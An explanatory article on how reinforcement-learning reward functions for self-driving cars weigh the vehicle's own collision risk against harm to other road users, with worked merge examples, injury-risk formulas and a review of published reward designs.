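# Weighing a self-driving car's own collision risk against harm to surrounding traffic in its reward function

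## How a driving reward weighs a vehicle's own risk against the risk to others

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a formula scores the result, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. In automated driving, the software is a policy, the learned rule that maps what a vehicle observes to what it does. The formula is the reward function, which scores each moment of driving. Engineers usually write it by hand, adding points for speed or distance covered (the progress reward) and subtracting points for crashes. The relative sizes of these amounts determine how much crash risk the trained policy accepts in exchange for progress.

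Some of those trades move danger from one person to another. A car that squeezes into a gap at the end of a ramp spares its own passengers a hard stop but forces the driver behind to brake. Researchers call the automated vehicle the ego vehicle. The others are pedestrians, cyclists and people in surrounding vehicles. Training accounts for their safety only as far as the reward function includes it, so the designer must decide how much a unit of their risk counts against a unit of the ego vehicle's, often by setting a single number.

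### One merge, from observation to policy

*RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024) trained a policy to merge from an on-ramp onto a two-lane highway in a traffic simulator. Ten times per simulated second, the policy receives an observation of 14 numbers: the speeds of the ego vehicle and of up to five neighbours, the gaps between them, the ego vehicle's position and the lane layout. It returns an action, either one of 13 accelerations between −3 and +3 m/s² or a lane change. The simulator then advances all the traffic by a tenth of a second, and the reward function scores the new situation.

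Training maximises the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Poots set the discount factor γ to 0.99. A reward four seconds (40 steps) away then counts for 0.99⁴⁰, or about two-thirds, of its full value, so braking now can increase the total reward if it opens a good gap four seconds later. With γ at zero, a policy would not learn to slow down for a gap it had not yet reached.

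The policy is a small neural network that outputs a probability for each action. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return from each situation. The algorithm raises an action's probability when the return is higher than the critic predicted and lowers it when the return is lower, with a cap on each change. Poots trained the policy for 15 million steps, or about 17 days of simulated driving, in traffic where half the drivers in the lane next to the ramp did not cooperate. No one writes rules about courtesy or danger, so anything the policy learns about either comes from the reward.

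Most driving rewards contain little that a policy could use to learn about others in this way. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page, which documents a popular set of simple driving simulations, gives one of the shortest formulas in use, a coefficient times the ego vehicle's speed, minus another coefficient if it collides. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers on policies trained in CARLA, an open-source simulator, and sorts their reward terms into sixteen named categories and a remainder. Penalties for the ego vehicle's collisions, terms for speed and terms for staying near the lane centre are among the most common. None of the sixteen categories covers injury to others separately from those collisions, though the remainder includes a penalty for coming too close to pedestrians.

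A collision penalty also distinguishes poorly between crashes. In its simplest form it is a fixed amount, and Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that a slow bump then gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designers scale the penalty with the ego vehicle's speed. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for learned driving, uses a weight drawn at random between 0 and 3 during training, plus a tenth of the speed. This penalizes fast crashes more heavily, but the penalty still doesn't depend on who is hurt.

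### Risk, party by party

To weigh one party's risk against another's, a designer needs a figure for each. The usual definition of collision risk multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm, meaning the estimated severity of injury to that party if the collision happens. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, used this definition in a planner, which generates candidate paths and picks the one that scores best under a formula. Their planner uses a neural network to predict where other road users will go, but the choice of path involves no learning. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same risk calculation in reinforcement learning, where it shapes a trained policy.

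To estimate the collision probability, Li and Okhrin first predict each neighbour's most likely position at every moment, with a spread around it, and check whether the outlines of the two road users would overlap if the prediction were exactly right. If they would not, the probability is zero. Otherwise, they measure the distance D between the ego vehicle's planned position and the neighbour's predicted one, in units of the spread, and convert it to exp(−D²/2), which is 0.61 at one unit and 0.14 at two. Strictly, this is the chance that the neighbour turns out to be further from its predicted position than the ego vehicle is, so it works better as a score of closeness than as a crash frequency. Both studies then use the risk at the riskiest moment of a planned path as the risk of the whole path.

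Harm comes from a curve that Geisslinger and colleagues fitted to US crash reports, one version for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. It gives the probability of a serious injury:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The three coefficients come from the data, and c_area depends on where the impact lands. The input that matters most here is Δv, the change in speed that the crash forces on a party. For a crash between A and B it is

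Δv of A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × closing speed

where m stands for mass. The closing speed is the difference of the two speeds if one vehicle runs into the back of another and their sum if they meet head-on. The formula follows from conservation of momentum, on the assumption that the two move on together after the impact.

When a 1,500 kg car and a 15,000 kg truck collide at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car's speed changes by 15,000/16,500 × 10, about 9.1 m/s, and the truck's changes by 1,500/16,500 × 10, about 0.9 m/s. Both drivers face the same probability of this collision, but the car's driver faces greater harm and therefore greater risk.

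Injury data bear out the size of the gap. *The relationship between road traffic collision dynamics and traumatic brain injury pathology*, which draws on detailed reconstructions of British crashes, reports no moderate or severe brain injury in car occupants below a Δv of 19 km/h. The car in the example undergoes 33 km/h and the truck 3. In Australia, according to *Identifying Interactive Factors That May Increase Crash Risk*, people in cars are ten times likelier than people in trucks to suffer serious or fatal injury when the two collide, and they account for 78% of the deaths. (That ten matches the mass ratio above by luck. Harm does not rise in proportion to Δv, and trucks vary.)

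When a car hits a pedestrian, nearly all the injury risk falls on the pedestrian. For a collision at 32 km/h, the brain-injury study treats the pedestrian's Δv as the car's full speed and estimates a 26% risk of moderate or severe brain injury. By the momentum formula, a 1,500 kg car hitting a 75 kg pedestrian at that speed slows by only about 1.5 km/h. A reward described as "counting only the ego" might count only injury to the ego vehicle's occupants, in which case it would barely penalize this collision. It might instead penalize every collision involving the ego vehicle, in which case it would apply the full penalty even though it has no term for the pedestrian.

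Learned driving policies seldom account for vehicle mass. In *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) observed that earlier work mostly estimates how likely a crash is and overlooks how bad it would be. They included the weights of surrounding vehicles in the reward for a highway driving policy. But their indicator rates the threat those vehicles pose to the ego vehicle, so a heavy neighbour raises the ego vehicle's own risk. To protect a light neighbour from a heavy ego vehicle, the same formula would have to rate the threat the ego vehicle poses to the neighbour.

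### Three things that "harm to others" can mean

The plainest meaning of "risk to others" is the risk of injury to the other party in a crash with the ego vehicle, and Li and Okhrin use this meaning. For every possible collision, they compute one risk for the ego vehicle and one for the other party. They train one version of the policy on a "selfish" cost that includes only the ego vehicle's risk and another on an "ethical" cost that includes both.

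The ego vehicle can also help cause third-party collisions, which are crashes between other road users, without being hit itself. For example, when it merges, a driver who brakes for it may be hit from behind by a truck. A penalty on the ego vehicle's own collisions misses this crash, as does a sum of probability times harm over every pair of road users that includes the ego vehicle. *Prediction-aware and Reinforcement Learning based Altruistic Cooperative Driving* (2022), which trains policies, comes closer than most to accounting for such crashes. Its reward for each automated vehicle includes the crashes of nearby vehicles, with less influence for those further away. But it adds those crashes to the same vehicles' speed and distance travelled, and applies a single weight to the total.

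The third meaning, which is very common in learned driving, is lost comfort or time. Poots' reward has a term for the vehicles directly ahead and behind in the target lane. It rises with the size of the gap the ego vehicle picks, and falls if the ego vehicle enters off-centre or slower than the vehicle behind. These factors have some bearing on safety, but none is a probability of injury. The crash penalty is a fixed −20 that is not part of the weighting, so raising the weight on others does not make their injuries count more relative to the ego vehicle's. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021), which also trains policies, measures the benefit to a human driver by a quantity such as speed, with a bonus for a successful merge.

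*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) is further removed from collision risk. It trains automated vehicles to choose routes through a city, using a reward based only on travel time. Its "collaborative" setting gives equal weight to a vehicle's own travel time and the average for its group, which includes other automated vehicles but gives human drivers zero weight.

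All of these are weights on others in some sense. If raising one of them makes other drivers faster or gives them bigger gaps, that is at best indirect evidence about whether those drivers would be hurt less.

### Three ways to write the weight

A designer who has decided what to count, and has one risk figure for the ego vehicle and another for others, must still weigh the two against each other. Researchers write this trade-off in three ways.

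The first form uses a weight on others, λ, between 0 and 1:

cost = (1 − λ) × ego risk + λ × others' risk

At λ = 0 only the ego vehicle counts, at λ = 1 only others do, and at λ = 1/2 the two count equally. *Linear Differential Games for Cooperative Behavior Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Kessler, Esterle and Knoll, 2021) also uses weights that sum to one, but in a planner that does not learn. Its λ is the weight on the ego vehicle, so it corresponds to 1 − λ here. The weights apply to deviation from a desired path and jerky motion, while separate constraints rule out collisions.

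Others leave the ego vehicle's term alone and multiply everybody else's by an exchange ratio, β:

cost = ego risk + β × others' risk

*Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes another planner of this form, with rewards in place of risks. The ratio, called a cooperation factor and also written λ, ranges from 0 (egoistic) to 1 (fully cooperative), so the planner can never value others above the ego vehicle.

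In learned driving the commonest notation is an angle, the social value orientation or SVO angle φ, which engineers borrowed from social psychology:

reward = cos φ × ego's reward + sin φ × others' reward

Poots uses it, with φ from 0 to 90 degrees. Dividing through by cos φ shows that tan φ is the exchange ratio, so all three convert:

β = λ / (1 − λ) = tan φ

Equal weight is λ = 1/2, β = 1 or φ = 45°.

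The conversion depends on how many others there are. In Kessler and colleagues' form, the others share a fixed total weight. With four other vehicles and half the weight on the ego vehicle, each of the four gets an eighth, a quarter of what the ego vehicle gets. In the 2018 planner, each additional vehicle adds its own full β, so the combined weight of the others grows with traffic. On a busy road, the same nominal setting can therefore produce a fairly selfish vehicle in Kessler and colleagues' form but a considerate one in the 2018 planner.

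### The merge, worked through

Put some invented figures on the merge. If the ego vehicle merges now, its own risk is 2 and others' risk is 6. If it waits for a later gap, its own risk rises to 3, because the ramp is running out, and others' risk falls to 1. Under the λ form,

merging costs 2(1 − λ) + 6λ = 2 + 4λ

waiting costs 3(1 − λ) + 1λ = 3 − 2λ

The two are equal at λ = 1/6. The vehicle merges below that value and waits above it. In the β form, merging has a weighted risk of 2 + 6β and waiting has 3 + β, so they are equal at β = 0.2. The angle whose tangent is 0.2 is about 11.3°. Merging lowers the ego vehicle's risk by 1 unit and raises the risk to others by 5, so the vehicle merges only if others' risk is weighted less than a fifth as heavily as its own.

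But waiting also takes time, and the progress reward charges for time. Call the charge c and leave it outside the weighting, where Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, for instance, has its costs for mobility and comfort. Waiting now costs 3 − 2λ + c, and the choice flips at

λ = (1 + c) / 6

Raising the delay penalty c raises the λ needed to make the vehicle wait, even though the risks are unchanged. With c = 2, the vehicle waits only if λ is above 1/2, so a designer who thought anything over 1/6 would be enough now has to value others more than the ego vehicle to get the same behaviour. At c = 5, the threshold reaches λ = 1. Above c = 5, the vehicle merges even if the formula counts only the risk to others.

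The delay cost also breaks the tidy conversion between notations. The Farama Foundation's page notes that scaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and this is what makes the three forms interchangeable, but it holds only if every term scales together. Leave c at 2 in all three and the flips no longer agree:

| Form | Cost of merging | Cost of waiting | Flip at c = 0 | Flip at c = 2 | The c = 2 flip, as λ |
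|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 2 + 4λ | 3 − 2λ + c | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| β | 2 + 6β | 3 + β + c | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| φ | 2 cos φ + 6 sin φ | 3 cos φ + sin φ + c | 11.3° | 34.4° | 0.41 |

Any other term left outside the weighting also changes in relative size as the angle changes. Poots' crash penalty is −20 at every angle, but the multiplier on the ego vehicle's utility drops from 1 at φ = 0 to 0.71 at 45°. Relative to that utility, the penalty grows from 20 to 28. A comparison across angles therefore varies the relative weight of a crash as well as the concern for others.

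So a published λ can't be interpreted without the progress reward used with it. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026), on learned merging, also links the weight on progress to the emphasis on safety. It varies how aggressively the surrounding vehicles drive by changing only their weight on keeping speed, and treats a larger weight as equivalent to less emphasis on a safe distance.

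The problem arises even when a reward contains only the ego vehicle's collisions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, took nine published driving rewards and compared two trips under each: a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher. They then asked how often a car could crash before the reward rated driving no better than staying parked. By that test none of the nine demanded safer driving than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, and the strictest would still approve a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.)

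A rough version of the check works on Li and Okhrin's reward, which gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle. Without the smaller terms added along the way, a car that arrives on two trips in seven and crashes on the other five scores the same on average as one that never moves. Li and Okhrin use constrained training, rather than the reward, to keep crashes rare. This training maximises the reward while keeping a separate measure of risk below a limit.

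Penalizing every second of delay can make a crash the higher-scoring choice. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a vehicle stuck behind a stationary obstacle, where the penalties for waiting eventually add up to more than the penalty for driving into it. The Farama Foundation bars negative rewards in its simulations for a similar reason. When a collision ends the episode, a policy that loses points at every step can score higher by crashing early.

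Designers and critics disagree about what belongs in the reward. Some would count only the ego vehicle's own outcomes, above all its collisions, with no separate term for what happens to others. Some would add others' outcomes under a single weight (λ, β or φ in the merge). A third group doubts that any single weight is adequate, and relies on principles for sharing risk fairly and on limits to the risk that anyone may have to bear.

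## The case for counting only the vehicle's own collisions

Most learned driving policies train on a reward that counts only the ego vehicle's own collisions. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues cites twelve works that use the simplest version, a fixed penalty. Two works instead vary the penalty with the kind of road user the vehicle hits, two scale it with the damage, and one uses the square of the ego vehicle's speed. Some also penalize the ego vehicle for near misses or for a low time to collision (TTC) with another road user, which is the number of seconds until the two would collide if both kept their present speed and path.

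Some designers deliberately keep the reward this short. The speed-and-collision formula in highway-env, the Farama Foundation's set of simulations, gives no reward for keeping a safe distance. Its designers reason that the car ahead could brake at any time, so a policy that follows too closely will sometimes hit it, and the collision penalty alone should teach the policy to leave more room.

A much more elaborate reward can still leave out other people's injuries. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, trained a policy to cross junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. A crash subtracts between 25 and 50 points, depending on the ego vehicle's speed, and progress adds at most 1 point per step. They added a risk term that compares the gap to each neighbour with the gap needed in a bad case. When the ego vehicle is following another car, for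 example, the bad case is that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can while the ego vehicle accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently. Only the riskiest neighbour counts, so the term penalises endangering two drivers no more than endangering one. It also doesn't depend on who would be hurt, or how badly.

Adding the risk term reduced crashes. In the densest traffic, the policy collided in 62.7% of test runs without it and 38.8% with it. But the share of runs that ended off the road rose from zero to 12.8%, so the combined failure rate fell less, from 62.7% to 51.6%. The scenarios contained only vehicles and static obstacles, whereas on a real street, leaving the road could put people on the pavement at risk.

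### What large-scale training rewards

The largest recent training runs use self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the traffic and learn from each other's behaviour. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at Apple on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, with up to 150 road users in each simulated world. Their nine-part reward gives points for reaching goals, staying in lane and moving forward, and deducts them for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and time spent moving. The collision penalty has the same form as in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a random weight plus a tenth of the speed in m/s. Each road user gets its own weight, so the simulated drivers vary in recklessness. For the safest driving, they set the weight to its maximum of 3, so a crash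 at 10 m/s loses 4 points, while reaching a goal or an intermediate waypoint earns 1.

None of the reward function's nine parts covers a crash between two other road users. When two simulated vehicles collide, each is penalized for its own collision but not for what happens to the other. A driver whose bad merge makes two others collide receives no penalty for their crash.

Later self-play work has kept this collision term. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a teacher policy, which a second, camera-based policy then learned to imitate. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists their own tailored rewards. That could make simulated pedestrians behave more realistically, but it doesn't by itself add a pedestrian's injury to a car's reward.

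The closest exceptions are reward functions that also account for the vehicle behind. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) puts separate weights on the ego vehicle's time gap to the vehicle ahead and the following vehicle's time gap to the ego vehicle. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) also appears to score both gaps at every step, alongside a crash penalty of about 3,000. Both designs discourage the policy from braking sharply in front of another vehicle, but the collision they guard against would still involve the ego vehicle.

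### When the weight on others cancels out

For many crashes, leaving the other party out changes nothing. Suppose a crash would put the same risk, R, on the ego vehicle and on the other party. With a weight on others of λ, its cost is

(1 − λ)R + λR = R

whatever λ is. Two cars of equal mass come close to this case. More generally,

(1 − λ) × ego risk + λ × others' risk = ego risk + λ × (others' risk − ego risk)

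so λ multiplies only the difference between the two risks. It matters when one party would be hurt more than the other, or when the ego vehicle is not in the crash at all. It can even make a vehicle less careful. If the ego vehicle is a small car and the other party is a heavy truck, the truck's risk is the smaller one, and raising λ lowers the cost of hitting it.

The form with an exchange ratio behaves differently. There the equal-harm crash costs

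R + βR = (1 + β)R

and raising β from 0 to 1 doubles its cost relative to the progress reward. Suppose going now carries a risk of 2 for each party, while waiting carries no risk but costs 3 in delay. In the λ form the vehicle always goes, since 2 is less than 3. In the β form it waits once β exceeds 0.5. It looks considerate, but a designer who ignored the other driver and multiplied the ego vehicle's own risk by the same 1 + β would get identical behaviour.

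Some invented risks show where concern for others and general caution come apart:

| Event | Ego risk | Others' risk | Cost at λ = 0 | Cost at λ = 1/2 | Cost at β = 1 | Ego risk doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar cars collide | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ego car collides with a truck | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 |
| Ego car hits a pedestrian | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Two others collide, ego untouched | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

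In the first row the last two columns agree, so an experiment made up of such crashes can't distinguish a policy that counts others' risk from one that only puts more weight on its own. If adding others' risk to the ego vehicle's reduces crashes, the result needs to be compared with that of a policy trained on (1 + β) times the ego risk alone. Any improvement over that policy comes from counting others. Tests with pedestrians, trucks or third-party collisions are the most informative because the two columns differ in those cases.

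The zero in the pedestrian row applies only to a reward that counts injuries to the ego vehicle's occupants. The usual penalty on contact has the advantage of protecting others in every crash that involves the ego vehicle, even though it has no term for them.

### A simpler signal, and what it leaves out

An ego-only reward is also easier to compute. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' simulator detects a collision by checking whether the outlines of two road users overlap. It doesn't simulate the impact, so it produces no estimate of injury. A reward based on harm would also need the road users' masses and an injury model. According to the 2024 review, collision damage on real roads is extremely difficult to calculate.

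Every added term also needs a weight. In their survey of 19 papers on learned driving, Knox and colleagues found that at least 13 rewarded following rules of thumb, such as staying near the lane centre or not changing lanes. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy looked right. A weight on harm to other traffic would be one more number to adjust in this way. But Knox and colleagues also warn against leaving outcomes out, since an omitted outcome has no effect on the reward. Their list of what a driving reward should cover includes the effects on pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars.

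Training must also link each penalty to the action that led to it, which is easier for the ego vehicle's own collisions. When the ego vehicle hits something, the penalty arrives at that moment, usually soon after the mistake. A bad merge may lead to a collision between other vehicles several seconds later, behind the ego vehicle, after other drivers have made their own choices. In Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' training, each road user observes at most the 20 nearest others. A penalty for a crash outside that set would appear random given the policy's observations, and random penalties slow learning. Training on others' crashes can therefore be expected to need more data, however much those crashes matter.

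A policy also cannot observe what other drivers want. In the same training, road users observe each other's positions, speeds and sizes, but not their accelerations, destinations or driving styles. This is a serious problem for reward functions that include other drivers' progress, since progress depends on where they are going. It is a weaker objection to counting their injuries, because a driver's destination helps to predict a crash but isn't needed to recognize that the crash would cause harm.

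Self-play also provides evidence that cooperative driving can emerge without any reward for it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested vehicles on a road where an obstruction forces several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After 5 billion, they had begun to merge, though those in the leftmost lane usually failed. By 100 billion, all of them got through reliably. Each vehicle had learned to fit in with the others because it would be in the crash if it didn't.

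A reward that counts only the vehicle's own collisions can miss harm it causes without hitting anyone. In another test, a car accelerated towards the ego vehicle from behind, and the policy avoided it by briefly entering the oncoming lane. If someone had been coming the other way, the reward would have penalised the policy for hitting them but not for making them swerve off the road.

Policies that learn only from copies of themselves may also learn habits that don't suit human traffic. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that these habits can be effective but alien conventions, and they add a small amount of human driving data to counter this. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* compared a policy's collision rate among copies of itself with its rate among vehicles that follow a standard car-following formula. The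 two rates differed more under a complex reward with terms for comfort and lane-keeping than under a simple one. Adding terms therefore doesn't necessarily help, but leaving them out can also cause problems. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in a similar way and traced some of their failures to a missing incentive to stop at stop signs.

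There is also a moral argument that a vehicle owes a special duty to its passengers, because they have handed over control and can't brake or steer for themselves. Knox and colleagues call passengers critical stakeholders, and accept that the weight on each group's interests will differ between vehicles. But they also name nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents as stakeholders. A special duty could justify an exchange ratio below 1, but a ratio of zero would need a further argument. The usual contact penalty doesn't reflect such a duty anyway, because it is the same for a collision that could kill a passenger as for one at the same speed that could only hurt a pedestrian.

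### Crash penalties too small for the job

Even a designer who accepts all this must make the collision penalty large enough, and none of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues tested did. To find a reward's break-even point between driving and staying parked, they solve for the probability p of arriving safely that makes the two options equal:

parked score = p × score for arriving + (1 − p) × score for crashing

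The crash happens halfway, so the distance per collision is

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The more recent reward in *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives 10 points for reaching the target and deducts 5 for a crash. If a parked car scores zero and the smaller terms for distance and speed are left out, driving breaks even with parking when p, the probability of completing a trip, is 1/3. The car then averages half a completed trip per crash, plus the half trip before the crash, so on a 5 km route the break-even point is one collision every 5 km.

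The estimated crash rate for a drunk teenager, the safety standard that all nine rewards did not require, is the rate of police-reported crashes for American drivers aged 16 and 17 multiplied by 37. Drivers of that age crash most often per kilometre, and 37 is an estimate of how much a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more multiplies the risk. US law allows sober teenagers to drive and forbids drunk driving, so the sober and drunk rates give very rough bounds on the risk that society accepts.

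Designers can defend a light crash penalty by arguing that a heavy one teaches a beginner policy never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives well, or start with a light penalty and raise it to its proper value as the policy improves. They also suggest expressing the whole reward in money. The crash penalty could then be based on the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of a statistical life, $11.6 million, instead of trial and error. Their monetary reward adds up the gains and losses of everyone affected, so it would no longer be ego-only.

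Those nine rewards date from 2017 to 2020. Later ones differ in form, but several would still do badly on the test. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) charges 200 for a crash and pays the vehicle's speed in m/s at every step. It also charges 200 for each step with a dangerously low TTC to the vehicle ahead, so many crashes would cost more than the basic penalty. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) pays 1 for reaching the goal and charges 0.75 for each collision. Its vehicles can carry on after a crash, so one that hits something and then arrives scores 0.25, more than one that never moves. The table gives rough break-even points for these rewards, leaving out their smaller terms:

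| Reward | Year | Pay for progress | Cost of a crash | Break-even with standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* | 2024 | speed in m/s, every step | 200 | one crash per 25 steps at 8 m/s |
| *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* | 2024 | 10 on arrival | 5 | two crashes per completed trip |
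| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | 2025 | 1 on arrival | 0.75 | four crashes per three arrivals |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | 2025 | 25 or 50 on arrival | 25 to 50 | about one full-speed crash per well-centred arrival |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | 2025 | 1 per goal | 4 at 10 m/s | one crash per four goals |
| Rowe and colleagues | 2026 | 1 on arrival | 4 at 10 m/s | one crash per four arrivals |

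Rowe and colleagues' training runs last up to 20 seconds, or 200 metres at 10 m/s. Knox and colleagues' formula then gives a break-even point of 4.5 × 200 metres, or one collision every 900 metres. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, nearly a million times as far, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because many minor bumps are never reported.

Yet the policy that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained, with the same collision term, averaged 3 million km between incidents. The test conditions were favourable, with every vehicle running the same policy on its most careful settings and with perfect knowledge of nearby positions, but the result still shows that a reward's break-even point doesn't predict how often the trained policy will crash. The break-even point compares a crash with the value of a whole trip, whereas the choice in ordinary driving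 is usually between a small risk and a short delay. Their discount factor reduces the value of a goal by about 0.3% for each second of delay, while a crash at 10 m/s subtracts four times the value of a goal. Waiting a few seconds to avoid a crash therefore earns the policy more reward.

The objection by Knox and colleagues still holds when no safe way of driving is available. People sometimes stay at home in severe weather, but a policy trained with a four-point penalty per crash and a one-point reward per arrival would score higher by setting out unless the chance of a crash was at least one in five.

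Developers can add protection outside the reward. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving software for trucks, says that a separate safety layer screens the paths its learned planner proposes, using collision checks and other constraints. A designer can also raise the collision penalty. Multiplying it by a thousand would make a policy much less likely to set out in a storm. But a pile-up behind the vehicle would still not reduce the policy's reward, because the penalty applies only to crashes the vehicle is in.

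## The case for adding harm to others under a single weight

A designer can make the reward function count that pile-up by adding a term for harm to other road users, multiplied by a weight. Traffic engineers were already using such a weight in 2007, but to make simulated drivers change lanes the way people do.

### The politeness factor

They named their rule MOBIL, for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), who devised it, describe it in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*. Nothing in it learns. A standard car-following formula predicts how a lane change would alter the accelerations of three vehicles: the driver's own, the one it would move in front of (the new follower) and the one it would leave behind (the old follower). The driver changes lanes if

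own gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

Braking counts as a negative gain, and the threshold stops drivers from changing lanes for a trivial benefit. The politeness factor p is an exchange ratio that plays the same role as β in the merge example. At p = 0, the driver ignores both followers. According to Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, most other lane-change models amount to this. At p = 1, the followers' accelerations count as much as the driver's own. Kesting and colleagues saw realistic behaviour at around p = 0.2, which corresponds to λ = 1/6. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) adds that a negative p produces aggressive drivers.

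Suppose a lane change would raise the driver's acceleration by 0.9 m/s², lower the new follower's by 2.5 and raise the old follower's by 0.3. The left side comes to 0.9 − 2.2p. With a threshold of 0.2, the driver changes lanes at p = 0.2 but not at p = 0.5. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* points out that counting the old follower's gain also lets a pushy driver get a slower one ahead to move over, because the slower driver gives some weight to the pushy driver's benefit.

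But p applies only to braking that is already within the safe limit. A separate condition forbids any lane change that would make the new follower brake harder than about 4 m/s², whatever the value of p. If the car-following formula never produces a crash, lane changes under this condition won't either. A realistic value of 0.2 for p is therefore no evidence that drivers value other people's injuries at a fifth of their own.

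### Charging for the trouble a car causes

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, started from a problem with planners that predict how people will react. Such a planner can work out that a human driver will brake if it cuts in, so it cuts in. They added a charge for this:

cost = own cost + λ_c × max(0, other driver's cost − comparison cost)

λ_c is also an exchange ratio, despite the symbol, because it ranges from zero to infinity. Each driver's cost covers closeness to other vehicles, speed, comfort and distance from the goal. Closeness is related to safety, but the cost doesn't include an estimate of injury. The comparison cost is what the other driver would have faced in an alternative scenario. Sun and colleagues tried three scenarios: the automated car is absent, it does whatever suits the other driver best, or it carries on as it was.

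Sun and colleagues' car plans instead of learning a policy. Every tenth of a second, it looks one second ahead, computes the human's best response to each plan and picks the plan with the lowest cost. This requires the human's cost function, which they assume the car has.

In a simulated merge, the selfish car left a small gap and the human had to brake. As λ_c rose, the gap grew until the human could keep a steady speed. When the human started out slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind the human instead. At a left turn across an oncoming driver, the selfish car turned immediately and forced the driver to brake, while the courteous car waited in the middle of the junction.

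All three comparisons give the same answer in these cases, but their answers differ when a human driver wants to turn right and the automated car is approaching from the left. If the baseline is a world without the car, or one with a perfectly helpful car, the automated car yields because going first would delay the human. If the baseline is the car continuing at its present speed, it goes first because continuing adds no delay relative to that baseline. A designer therefore has to choose the baseline as well as the weight.

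The car was also courteous to only one person. In a test with a third vehicle, a high enough λ_c made the automated car back up to block the vehicle behind it, so that the favoured human could pass undisturbed. Sun and colleagues call this truly collaborative but grant that it may not be practical on real roads. The formula leaves out the blocked driver, who fares worse than if the automated car had been selfish.

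They then looked for courtesy in human driving, using 153 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway. From 100 of them they inferred the cost function that best explained the drivers' behaviour, once with a courtesy term and once without. They used each version to plan the other 53. The courteous version came closer to what the drivers had done and left more space for the driver behind. An extra term will always help to fit the first 100, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, so the result on the other 53 is the one that matters. It is decent evidence that people avoid making the driver behind brake. Their reasons are less clear, since someone who only fears being hit from behind would also leave room. (The version without courtesy did include distance to surrounding cars, which should capture some of that fear.)

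### An angle from psychology

The SVO angle comes from psychology, where researchers assess people's social value orientation by asking them to divide resources between themselves and another person, according to UBC Sauder's *Social Value Orientation (SVO) Slider*. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) introduced one widely used version, the slider, in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*. The angle itself dates from an older test, the ring measure, which plots the payoff to oneself on the horizontal axis and the payoff to the other person on the vertical axis (*Social Propensities*, 2017). The angle is the direction of a person's choices on this plane. At 0° they care only about their own payoff, at 45° about the joint payoff, and at 90° only about the other person's. At −45° they are competitive and will give up some of their own payoff to increase their lead over the other person.

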